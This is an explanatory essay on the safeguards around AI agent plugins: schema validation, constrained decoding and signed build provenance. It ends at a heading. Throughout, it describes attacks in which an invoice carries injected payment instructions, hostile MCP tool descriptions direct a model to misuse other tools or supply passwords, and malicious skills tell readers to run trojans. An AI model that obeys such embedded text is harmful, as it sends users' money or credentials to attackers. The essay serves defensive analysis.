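# What each safeguard layer guarantees for AI agents and their plugins

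## How a plugin reaches an agent, and what counts as a guarantee

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software, called the runtime. The model can only write text, so every effect the agent has on the world passes through the runtime. To open a file or send money, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The runtime either carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, or refuses it. The loop repeats until the task ends.

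Plugins are add-ons that third parties write to extend what an agent can do. Most are either skills or MCP servers. A skill is a folder that contains a document called SKILL.md, with written instructions for the model, and often some scripts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a skill for code review. Its header contains a name, a description, trigger phrases such as "security audit" and a list of permissions, and its body instructs the agent to read every source file in a folder, run a Python script on each and write up the findings. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and the coding agents Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also accept them.

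The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. An MCP server describes each tool in plain language and provides a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values of a call. The schema covers only inputs and outputs. Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that a server with a tool labelled as file search may also run arbitrary shell commands, and that the protocol cannot detect this.

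Skills and MCP servers differ mainly in where the code runs. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP code as running on separately administered servers, and a skill's scripts as running on the user's own machine with all the user's privileges. In practice the distinction is less clear, because people also run MCP servers locally. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites audits in which local servers enabled major exploits with the privileges of the calling agent.

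### From author to effect

An author writes a skill as a folder and publishes it where others can find it. The registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com index public code repositories, and neither required a security review when researchers first crawled them in December 2025. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, checks skills before adding them to its catalogue. An author uploads a bundle or links to its source, three scanners inspect it, and a language model uses their results to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Koc and colleagues, two from the foundation behind OpenClaw and four from the chip company NVIDIA, also included a signing step in their outline of this process, but it was still a proposal in June 2026.

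According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The skill then runs inside the agent's existing session, with whatever shell, files, network access and credentials that session already has. The user approves nothing other than copying the folder.

Loading then happens in stages. At first the model receives only the skill's name and description. If these fit the task, the full instructions enter the model's context window (the text it reads before writing its next words), and scripts run only when the task needs them. By this point the plugin's instructions, the user's request and any fetched data form a single text. The model uses that text to produce a tool call, and the runtime executes the call, changing something such as a file, a message or a bank balance. Bhardwaj adds a last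 phase, persistence, for whatever the plugin leaves behind for later sessions.

Safeguards can apply at several points along this path, and some refer to capabilities. A capability is permission for one kind of effect on one kind of target, such as reading files in one folder. A plugin declares the capabilities it needs in a file called the manifest.

| Point on the path | Safeguard | What it examines |
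|---|---|---|
| Build, publication, installation | Build provenance | Signed evidence of which source code and which build system produced the package |
| After installation, before loading | Static analysis or proof | Whether the plugin could ever go beyond its declared capabilities |
| The model's choice of a tool call | Probabilistic verification | How often the model chooses wrongly |
| Arrival of the tool call at the runtime | Schema validation | Whether the call has the right form |
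| Between the tool call and its execution | Runtime authorisation | Whether a rule outside the model allows this action, in some designs with regard to where the arguments came from |
| Execution | Capability containment | What the running code can reach at all |

### Code that runs and text that steers

A plugin's scripts run as ordinary code, so a check on the agent's tool calls can miss what they do. A runtime that inspects tool calls may receive only a request to run a certain script, and the script can then open files and network connections without making any further tool call.

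The security company Koi found two skills on ClawHub that searched a prediction market as advertised but also fetched a remote script and ran it. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent, reports that the code responsible was a single line, around line 180, inside the normal search function. Using the skill as intended was therefore enough to give the attacker control of the machine.

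The other way is through text. Most of the malicious skills in the same audit had a "Prerequisites" section that told the reader to download a helper program, which was a trojan, or paste a command into a terminal. The same trick appears in 607 of the 703 real specimens (86.3%) in *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills. Such a skill need not contain any malicious code, because the harm comes from a person or an agent following the instruction.

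Reading the text is also a poor way to predict what an agent will do with it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports a test in which one agent followed the documentation of 39 skills in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Of the 144 commands the agent ran, 2 appeared word for word in the documentation, and 34.7% had a type of consequence not found in any code block in the skill's documentation. The sample is small and covers only one agent, but it suggests that a reviewer who approves every command in a SKILL.md has approved few of the commands that will run.

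Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes the result of installing such a package as complete control over the agent's identity, because nothing isolates the skill's logic from the agent's authority. Pandey and colleagues give a more exact account, in which installation creates no new privileges but lets the skill direct an agent that already has them.

### Where the harm comes from

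The obvious source of harm is a malicious publisher. Liu and colleagues distinguish between authors who mean harm from the start and attackers who take over an honest author's account, repository or dependency, but in both cases the user receives a bad package through the normal channel. Liu and colleagues also include negligent developers, who write insecure code that others can exploit.

Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that steers the model away from what its user asked. It doesn't require a malicious package. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes an attack on an agent using a benign skill. The skill has the agent summarise a fetched document, and the attacker's instructions in that document redirect the agent's tool calls.

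The third source is model error, with no attacker involved. Metere discusses a special case, in which an agent mistakenly writes itself a harmful new skill, and considers the outcome operationally indistinguishable from an attack. Simpler errors matter at least as much for an agent that handles money. A model can misread a number, confuse two similar names or repeat a payment.

### How many plugins are bad

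Researchers began counting bad skills when the format was about two months old, and the shares they report range from a fraction of a percent to more than a quarter. The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET (2026).

| Date of the data | Source | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Liu and colleagues (vulnerabilities) | 31,132 | 26.1% with at least one vulnerability |
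| January 2026 | Liu and colleagues (confirmed malice) | 98,380 | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| Early 2026 | Koi | 2,857 | 341 malicious (12%) |
| Mid-February 2026 | Koi | over 10,700 | 824 malicious (under 8%) |
| March to May 2026 | ESET | about 900,000 | over 3,000 malicious (0.3%), 25,000 suspicious |
| 31 May 2026 | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (38%) |
| July and August 2026 | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 206 malicious and 132 suspicious (5.4% together) |

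The 26.1% figure needs the most careful interpretation. It is a share of the 31,132 skills that the researchers analyzed after removing duplicates, near-empty files and dead links from the 42,447 they collected. Bhardwaj, for one, applies it to all 42,447. "Vulnerability" also covers three things that the detector could not reliably tell apart: deliberate malware, careless code, and patterns that could enable harm without anyone intending it, such as overly broad file access. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns severe enough to suggest malice.

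The 157 confirmed cases rest on much stronger evidence. Yi Liu, the first author of both studies, and a partly different team matched all 98,380 skills against 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and two of the researchers then manually reviewed the 762 that triggered an alarm. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run, so 157 is a minimum. A single actor published 54.1% of the confirmed cases.

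Koi's 12% is best read as a snapshot of an attack in progress, since 335 of the 341 skills it counted belonged to one campaign and the registry was still small. Later counts differ largely because "suspicious" has no common meaning. *Context Matters* (2026) gives the shares that marketplaces themselves report as suspicious: 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Flagged security tools inflate many of these numbers. In *SkillsMetric* (2026), an automatic scorer flagged 1.75% of 138,133 skill documents, but when the researchers read the top scorers, they found mostly legitimate software for penetration testing and virus scanning. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, about a third of the listings with any threat signal were dual-use offensive tools of this kind.

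Proven malware appears to make up well under 1% of large collections in most of these counts, and much more where a campaign is under way. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET's count of malicious skills rose from roughly 600 to over 3,000 within the company's reporting period, and in November *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a further batch. The ability to do harm is common, however. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands or reading credentials, in seven out of ten listings, most of which showed no sign of bad intent.

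Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. Nobody can read that many by hand, so registries rely on automatic scanners. The scanners rarely agree, and Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by a single scanner and not by the other two. To see which was right, Xiong and Zhang had two security specialists label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They weighted the results to represent the pool of 276 skills from which the sample came, and estimated that the best scanner caught 61% of the skills the specialists would flag and the worst caught 22%. The pool is small and does not represent the whole registry, but with error rates this high, a clean scan does not prove that a skill is safe.

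### Four questions to ask of any guarantee

A scan result, a signature and a mathematical proof can all pass for a guarantee that a plugin is safe. They become comparable once each has answers to the same four questions:

1. Which property does it establish?
2. Under which assumptions?
3. When does the check take place, and what carries it out?
4. How strongly does the property hold: always, except with some probability, or as evidence only?

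A clean verdict on ClawHub means roughly that the scanners and the reviewing model found no convincing sign of malice, which may not be the property an operator cares about. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* reports 705 skills that all three scanners and the registry's own judge rated clean, but that instruct an action many operators forbid outright. The verdict depends on the scanners being able to recognise the attack, and because the check happens at publication, it covers only the version scanned then. Even for that version, the verdict is only evidence. Cisco's documentation for its own skill scanner, which Bhardwaj quotes, states that "no findings does not mean no risk".

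Bhardwaj instead aims to guarantee that a skill cannot reach resources beyond those it declares. An analyser checks this before the skill runs, and the result is meant to always hold within the domain that the analysis models. Such an analysis is sound if it never misses a violation under its stated assumptions, though it may raise false alarms. The value of the guarantee depends heavily on these assumptions, and a guarantee that always holds under assumptions nobody can meet may be less useful than a good probability estimate under realistic ones.

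Some assumptions are about the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, called its trusted base. Metere states some of these assumptions explicitly by excluding attackers who have stolen the operator's signing key, altered the runtime or tampered with the audit log's storage. Any such attacker can get around the checks without breaking any of their rules.

### An invoice plugin and three failures

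Suppose a small company installs a plugin that pays its suppliers. The plugin is a skill with one script. It reads invoices from one folder, fetches exchange rates from one host, and calls pay(payee, amount, currency), a payment tool that the runtime provides. Its manifest declares only these three capabilities. When an invoice for 1,250.00 euros arrives, the model reads it, the script fetches a rate so that the company can keep its books in its own currency, and the model writes a call to pay with the supplier's name, 1250.00 and EUR. The runtime executes the call and sends the money. Metere classes such an action as irreversible because the runtime cannot restore the earlier state by itself.

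In Failure A, an update makes the script also read a credentials file elsewhere on the machine and send the contents to a host that the manifest does not mention. Payments continue as before, and the model need not take part in the theft. Koi found a supposed weather tool on ClawHub that did almost exactly this with OpenClaw's own configuration file, and attackers on another registry published harmless copies of existing skills and added the theft only after downloads had built up, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

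In failure B the plugin is genuine and its code is intact. Someone sends the company an invoice with an extra line instructing whoever processes it to pay a different account. The model follows the instruction and writes a payment call that names the attacker as payee. The plugin reads only its own folder and uses only the payment tool it declared.

Failure C has no attacker. The invoice is genuine and the payee is correct, but the model drops the comma and the decimal point when it copies the amount into the tool call. 1,250.00 becomes 125,000, and the supplier receives a hundred times what the company owes.

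## Schema validation: checking the form of a tool call

Before the runtime can execute a payment, it has to turn the model's text into a tool name and a set of arguments, and at that point it can also check whether the arguments have the right form. Most tools define that form in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data in JSON, the text format that models commonly use for tool calls. A schema for the pay tool could look like this:

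```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "payee":    { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 },
    "amount":   { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
    "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"] }
  },
  "required": ["payee", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema requires three fields and forbids any others. The payee must be non-empty text, and the amount must be a number above zero. The "enum" keyword restricts the currency to the listed values.

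For an invoice of 1,250.00 euros from a supplier called Keller Paper, the model should write:

```json
{ "payee": "Keller Paper", "amount": 1250.00, "currency": "EUR" }
```

A validator parses this text and confirms that it is a JSON object. It checks that the three required fields are present, that no others are, and that each value satisfies its part of the schema. This call passes, and the runtime sends the money. If the model had put the amount in quotation marks, as "1,250.00", and left out the currency, the validator would have found two violations, an amount given as text and a missing required field, and the runtime would have refused the call.

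### Schemas in MCP

The runtime provides the pay tool, so the runtime's developers write its schema. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the server that offers a tool also supplies its schema. The *Tools* section of the MCP specification (2026) says that each tool has an inputSchema for its arguments and may have an outputSchema for its results. It requires servers to validate all inputs. If a tool has an outputSchema, the server must return structured results that conform to it, but the client, the agent's side of the connection, only "should" check them before the model reads them.

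Output checks are rare because most servers give the client nothing to check. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the code of 22 popular MCP servers, classified 18 as returning only text. Ten of those turned their data into prose or a similar rendered format.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version of the specification, 2026-07-28, on the date in its name. The project's official blog had announced that tool schemas would gain Model Context Protocol support for the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema. McBride and Hungerford (2026), in *SEP-2106*, the proposal behind this change, explain that the top level of an input schema could previously contain only the fields' definitions, the list of required fields and the statement that the whole is an object. A developer could limit one field, but could not make the limit depend on another. Now an input schema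 must still describe an object but may use any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword, and an output schema may describe any JSON value. The pay tool could therefore have a maximum that applies only to euros:

```json
"if":   { "properties": { "currency": { "const": "EUR" } } },
"then": { "properties": { "amount": { "maximum": 5000 } } }
```

The larger vocabulary also gives a hostile server more means of attack. A schema can use the keyword "$ref" to refer to another schema, which may be at a web address. A validator that fetched every such address could contact services inside the company's network on the attacker's behalf. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore forbids automatic fetching from the network. Developers may offer fetching as an option, but it must be off by default. A validator should reject a schema with an unresolved outside reference instead of treating the schema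 as permissive.

An attacker can nest keywords that combine schemas, such as "anyOf", until validation takes very long. The specification only recommends limits to prevent this, for example on depth or validation time. McBride and Hungerford also warn that older clients may fail to validate input schemas that contain the new keywords, so a server's developer cannot assume that every client understands the euro limit above.

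### Rejecting bad calls or preventing them

A runtime can enforce a schema by letting the model write freely and rejecting calls that fail validation. MCP servers report these failures as tool results marked as errors, and clients should pass them on so that the model can correct the call and try again. The correction can introduce a new mistake. For example, to change the string "1,250.00" to a number, the model has to remove the quotation marks and the comma. If it also removes the decimal point, it produces failure C.

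The alternative, constrained decoding, prevents invalid calls while the model is writing. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding engine keeps track of which tokens could still lead to a valid call. It sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one. In the notation of Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, slightly simplified:

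q(t) = p(t) / α if the schema permits token t, and q(t) = 0 otherwise

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, q(t) is the probability after the constraint, and α is the sum of p over all permitted tokens. Reddy and colleagues call α the feasible mass.

Suppose the model has just written the field name "amount" and a colon. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each amount is a single token and that only four tokens are possible:

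| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation mark, to write the amount as text | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| A euro sign | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| 1250 | 0.27 | Yes | 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 |
| 125000 | 0.03 | Yes | 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10 |

The feasible mass, the probability that an unconstrained attempt produces a valid call, is 0.30. The constraint removes every malformed call, but the right amount is still nine times as likely as the wrong one. The probability that the first attempt is a valid call for the wrong amount rises from 3% to 10%, because the 70% of attempts that would have failed visibly now produce valid calls.

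In this example, rejecting invalid calls and retrying until one passes would give the same 90% and 10%. For longer outputs, rejection still leaves the relative probabilities of all valid outputs unchanged, but constrained decoding divides the probability of each valid output by the product of the feasible masses at all its positions. It therefore favours outputs that pass through positions where the model gave invalid tokens a high probability.

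*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts constrained decoding to agents, whose available tools change from one request to the next. The engine lets the model write freely until it produces the tag that opens a call to a particular tool, and then applies that tool's schema. In the paper's test, the engine prepared the schemas in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor, XGrammar, took more than a second. Total response time was within 6% of unconstrained generation, so speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the constraint off.

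### How much of a schema the engines enforce

Constrained decoding only works as described if the engine supports every keyword in the schema. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. The four open-source engines ran with a small Llama model, which generated one output per schema for an ordinary validator to check. The OpenAI and Gemini engines used their own models, so their results are not directly comparable with the others. The table gives the share of all schemas in each set that the engine accepted and produced valid output for.

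| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% accepted | under 1% accepted |

The pay tool resembles the schemas in the function-call column, where even the model alone did well. The two commercial services scored low almost entirely because of schemas they refused. When OpenAI's service accepted a schema, the output was valid 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the set. Geng and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy in which the provider supports only the features it can enforce reliably.

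When an engine rejects a schema, the failure is visible, but an engine can also accept a schema and silently enforce only part of it, which Geng and colleagues call under-constraining. They tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which groups its cases into 45 categories by feature. XGrammar allowed invalid output in at least one case in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one category. XGrammar also rejected far fewer schemas outright, so it had silent failures in place of visible ones. If an engine ignores the keyword "maximum", for instance, a payment limit in the schema has no effect on what the model writes.

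These results date from January 2025. Developers have since replaced or updated several of the engines, but providers still reject some schemas. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 2,761 web-extraction tasks, using the providers' own schema modes with the strict setting off. It counts 245 genuine schema rejections: 132 for size or compilation limits, 89 for unsupported ways of handling additional fields, 14 for other unsupported keywords and 10 for defective schemas. After a rejection, the test script retried the request in a mode that asks only for some JSON object. This fallback is reasonable in an experiment, but in a payment system it would let the task continue without the schema constraining the model's output.

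An operator can deal with both kinds of gap by running a full validator on the finished call, whether or not an engine constrained it. MCP already requires servers to do this.

### The cost to answer quality

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes a model's answers worse. Geng and colleagues found small gains. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model three reasoning tasks, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% without a constraint to between 81.6% and 83.8% with one. Reddy and colleagues found large losses on MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems:

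| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | Prompt describes the format | Same prompt, constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

Describing the format in the prompt caused little of the loss, so most of it comes from the constraint itself. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two groups gave the model different amounts of room to reason. Geng and colleagues' format had a reasoning field before the answer field, while the format Reddy and colleagues use as an illustration has only an answer field. Their example asks for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81. The constrained model answered 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

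Reddy and colleagues propose letting the model write an unconstrained draft and then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 47.6% to 58.6%, still well below its 76.0% with a plain prompt. The invoice plugin should probably let the model work out the payment in free text before the constraint begins, as Li and colleagues' engine allows, because the pay tool's three fields leave no space for calculation.

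### How often valid calls are wrong

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured form and content separately in the outputs of five small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model did 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function, with and without constrained decoding. Between 78.6% and 100% of a model's outputs matched the schema without constrained decoding, and all of them did with it. Content scores also improved, but still ranged from 0.93 to 1.00.

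Enforcing the schema fixed some errors but not others. Two models had written receipt prices as text, and once the engine forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct. Another task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model only ever called the search. Its output was still valid because the schema required at least one call, not both.

Chavan's content scores probably overstate how accurately models would handle payments. For function calls, the score covers only whether the model chose the right function and filled in the required fields, so one model received full marks for an email whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." For extracted values, the comparison ignores commas and full stops so that "TechCorp Inc." matches "TechCorp Inc". That rule would also treat 1,250.00 and 125,000 as equal if the amounts were written as text.

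*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) uses stricter scoring and shows a much wider gap between valid form and correct values. It tests whether models extract the right values from text, images and audio. Nearly all the models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. The image score matters for a company whose suppliers send scanned invoices.

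These figures don't measure the pay tool's error rate. A call with three fields is easier than many of the test items, and a strong current model should do better than the small ones in Chavan's experiment. But we can't use a high rate of valid calls to estimate how many are correct.

### The guarantee and its gaps

Schema validation guarantees that the arguments of every call the runtime executes have the declared form. Ordinary software outside the model checks each call when it arrives. If this validator implements every schema keyword correctly, no call can bypass it, and the schema is the one the operator intended, the guarantee holds even when an attacker controls everything the model writes.

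If the operator relies on constrained decoding alone, the guarantee also depends on the engine translating the schema exactly. Geng and colleagues note that this is hard to establish by testing, because a schema usually permits infinitely many outputs. The model must also finish writing the call. Constrained decoding ensures only that a partial output could still become valid, so if the model reaches its length limit after `"amount": 12`, the call is not yet valid. A strict parser rejects it, but a runtime that repairs broken JSON by adding the missing parts could pay 12 euros if the currency came before the amount.

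Schema validation doesn't guarantee anything about what a tool does with its arguments, as Bhardwaj's file-search example showed. The official Python library, documented in Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, derives the input schema from a function's parameters and the output schema from its return type. If the developer added a line to the function that uploaded a password file, both schemas would stay the same. MCP tools can also carry annotations that describe their behaviour, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a stricter, type-checked dispatcher that also compares the capability behind each call with the manifest.

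The last assumption, that the schema is the intended one, is the hardest to meet when a stranger runs the MCP server. Schemas and tool definitions contain plain-language descriptions that the model reads when it decides what to call, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, used tools from real MCP servers to measure how agents respond to such descriptions. In a typical case, the description of one tool tells the model to misuse a different, legitimate one. Agents built on the leading models of the time often complied and very rarely refused. Newer models may resist better, but a validator can't catch the resulting call to the legitimate tool, because the call is well formed.

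A hostile server can also use the field definitions to steal data. For example, its currency converter might have a required text field called "account_password". A model that knows the password may fill it in, and validation helps the attacker by rejecting any call that omits the field. MCP recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them, which would expose the trick to a user who reads the inputs.

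### The three failures

In failure A, the theft happens inside the script. Any request the runtime receives to run the script looks the same as it did before the update, so it passes schema validation. Changing the pay tool's schema would not help.

In failure B, the attacker's name is a non-empty piece of text, so the basic schema accepts it. A list of approved payees would not:

```json
"payee": { "type": "string", "enum": ["Keller Paper", "Marsh Freight", "Oduya Cleaning"] }
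```

A validator with this list rejects the payment and leaves an error that someone can investigate. Constrained decoding with the same list prevents the model from writing the attacker's name, but forces it to write one of the three names on the list. The model may choose Keller Paper or a supplier who is owed nothing, and either way no error shows that an invoice contained an attack. Rejection is therefore safer for fields like this one.

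The list also works only if the runtime looks up each supplier's account number itself. If the tool took the account number as a separate text field, the injected instruction could keep the name Keller Paper and change the number. Even then, an attacker who is already an approved supplier can use a hostile invoice to redirect other suppliers' payments.

In failure C, 125,000 passes the basic schema because it is a positive number. A maximum of 5,000 euros would stop it, but the same hundredfold error on an invoice of 50 euros or less would still pass. A lower maximum catches more errors but also blocks more genuine invoices, which a person then has to handle.

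Constrained decoding can again hide a problem that rejection would reveal. For example, a model may be about to copy an invoice amount of 60.00 euros as 6000. A validator would reject 6000 because it exceeds the schema's limit on the amount. An engine that enforces the limit digit by digit allows 6, 60 and 600 but forbids the last zero, so the model has to stop at 600. The resulting call is valid but pays the supplier ten times the correct amount.

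Both additions work because the operator knew something about legitimate payments and could write it down as a fixed list or number. A schema checks one call at a time, so it can't detect that the company has already paid an invoice. A limit that depends on who is asking or on the day's total needs runtime authorisation.

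## Supply-chain provenance: who built the plugin, and is it the one that runs

A schema describes the calls to a tool and stays the same when someone rewrites the code behind it. To detect a change like the one in failure A, the company needs evidence of who built the package, which source code they used, and whether the copy on the company's machine has changed since.

### From a hash to a signed update

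A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, its hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If someone changes one comma in the invoice plugin's script, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. To hash a folder, a tool hashes each file, lists the names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list.

An attacker who wants to replace the plugin without changing its hash needs about 2^256 attempts. A dishonest author can instead vary a harmless version and a harmful one until their hashes match, which takes about 2^128 attempts, still far too many to be feasible. Git, the version control system that most plugin authors use, by default identifies each commit (a saved state of the project) with an older function, SHA-1, whose hashes have 40 characters. Researchers produced two files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017,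 and Git has since added a check for the known form of that attack.

A matching hash shows that two copies are identical, but not who made them. If the hash comes from the same server as the package, an attacker who controls the server can replace both.

The author uses a private key to compute a digital signature on the package's hash, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. The user still has to find out whose key it is, and the author has to keep the private key safe for years.

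Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived one. A typical automated release works as follows:

1. The build service, such as GitHub Actions, gives the build job an identity token. The token is a short-lived signed statement of which repository and which workflow (the script that controls the build) the job belongs to.
2. The job generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
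3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that repository and workflow for ten minutes.
4. The job signs the package, records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and discards the private key.
5. The user's software verifies the signature and the certificate, checks that the signing happened within the ten minutes, and compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expected.

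The last comparison matters most. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore certificate, so a check that accepts any valid signature would also accept an attacker's.

Rekor's operators can add entries to the log, but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. Each entry is a leaf of a tree in which each node above the leaves is the hash of the two nodes below it, so the single hash at the top depends on every entry. Proving that a log of n entries contains a particular one takes only about log₂(n) hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. The log does not stop anyone from misusing an identity, but the rightful owner can search it for signatures made in their name.

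A signature on a package also leaves open how the package came about. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement that fills this gap. It consists of a subject, which is the hash of the package, and a predicate, which is a set of claims about it. Build provenance for the invoice plugin would look roughly like this, in simplified form:

```json
{
  "subject": { "name": "invoice-plugin-1.4.0.zip", "sha256": "9f2c..." },
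  "predicateType": "build provenance",
  "predicate": {
    "repository": "example/invoice-plugin",
    "commit": "41d0...",
    "workflow": "release.yml",
    "builder": "GitHub-hosted runner"
  }
}
```

A different predicate could hold other evidence, such as a test result or a proof about the plugin's behaviour. In-toto can also cover a whole production process. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps from writing the code to packaging it and the people or machines allowed to carry out each one. Each step produces a signed record of its inputs and outputs, and the user's software checks that the records are consistent with each other and match the layout.

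An old version of the plugin passes every check so far, because its signatures remain valid. An attacker who controls the download server could therefore keep offering last year's version, with a flaw that the author has since fixed. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for preventing this. A repository that follows it publishes four kinds of signed metadata:

- Root metadata lists the keys for the other three kinds and how many of them must sign.
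- Targets metadata gives the hash and size of each package.
- Snapshot metadata gives the current version of every targets file, so that an attacker cannot combine lists from different dates.
- Timestamp metadata identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, often within days.

The user's software starts from a root file that it already has. It rejects a timestamp file that has expired or is older than the last one it accepted, then follows the snapshot and targets files to the package's hash. This shows that the repository's key holders currently approve the package. If the root file requires, for example, three of five keys, a thief who steals one key can't take over, and the project can replace it. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys of its own certificate authority and log.

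### The SLSA build levels

Build provenance is only as reliable as the system that produces it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, therefore grades build systems:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists | Helps to find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | An outsider cannot forge provenance from a repository they do not control |
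| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys out of their reach | Code inside one build cannot forge provenance or affect another build |

Level 2 is enough to catch someone who publishes a fake copy of the invoice plugin under a similar name, since they cannot produce provenance that points to the genuine repository. However, the user has to trust every developer who can influence the build, because code those developers control can reach the signing process.

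At level 3 the user trusts the platform instead. One build must not be able to insert false entries into a cache that another build uses, read the platform's secrets, or affect the environment of a later build. On GitHub, developers can currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. SLSA notes that this moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

### The TanStack compromise

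The difference between the two levels became important on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, and its developers distribute them through npm, the main JavaScript package registry. Many MCP servers also come from npm. The attackers needed six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Tenable's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-45321*, reports exactly two malicious versions of each package.

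The attackers exploited a TanStack workflow that measured the size of proposed changes and ran outside contributors' code with the main repository's level of trust. They proposed a change whose code planted malicious files in a shared cache of dependencies. When TanStack's genuine release workflow later loaded that cache, the malicious code ran inside the workflow, read its identity token from memory and used the token to publish packages directly.

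Sigstore issued the attackers certificates for a genuine token, and the resulting attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch. A user who checked them would have found no difference from an ordinary release. The packages stole credentials, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that, further down the supply chain, the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

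SLSA's analysis shows that the malicious packages did not carry valid level 3 attestations, contrary to several press reports. npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and the attack violated all three isolation requirements that define level 3. SLSA has an interest in showing that its highest level did not fail, but its argument is easy to check, because a platform that lets one build poison another's cache does not meet a rule against cache poisoning.

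In August, attackers again published malicious code with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten such versions of a code-generation package. Socket attributes them to Mini Shai-Hulud, the malware campaign that also hit TanStack.

### Which controls would have helped

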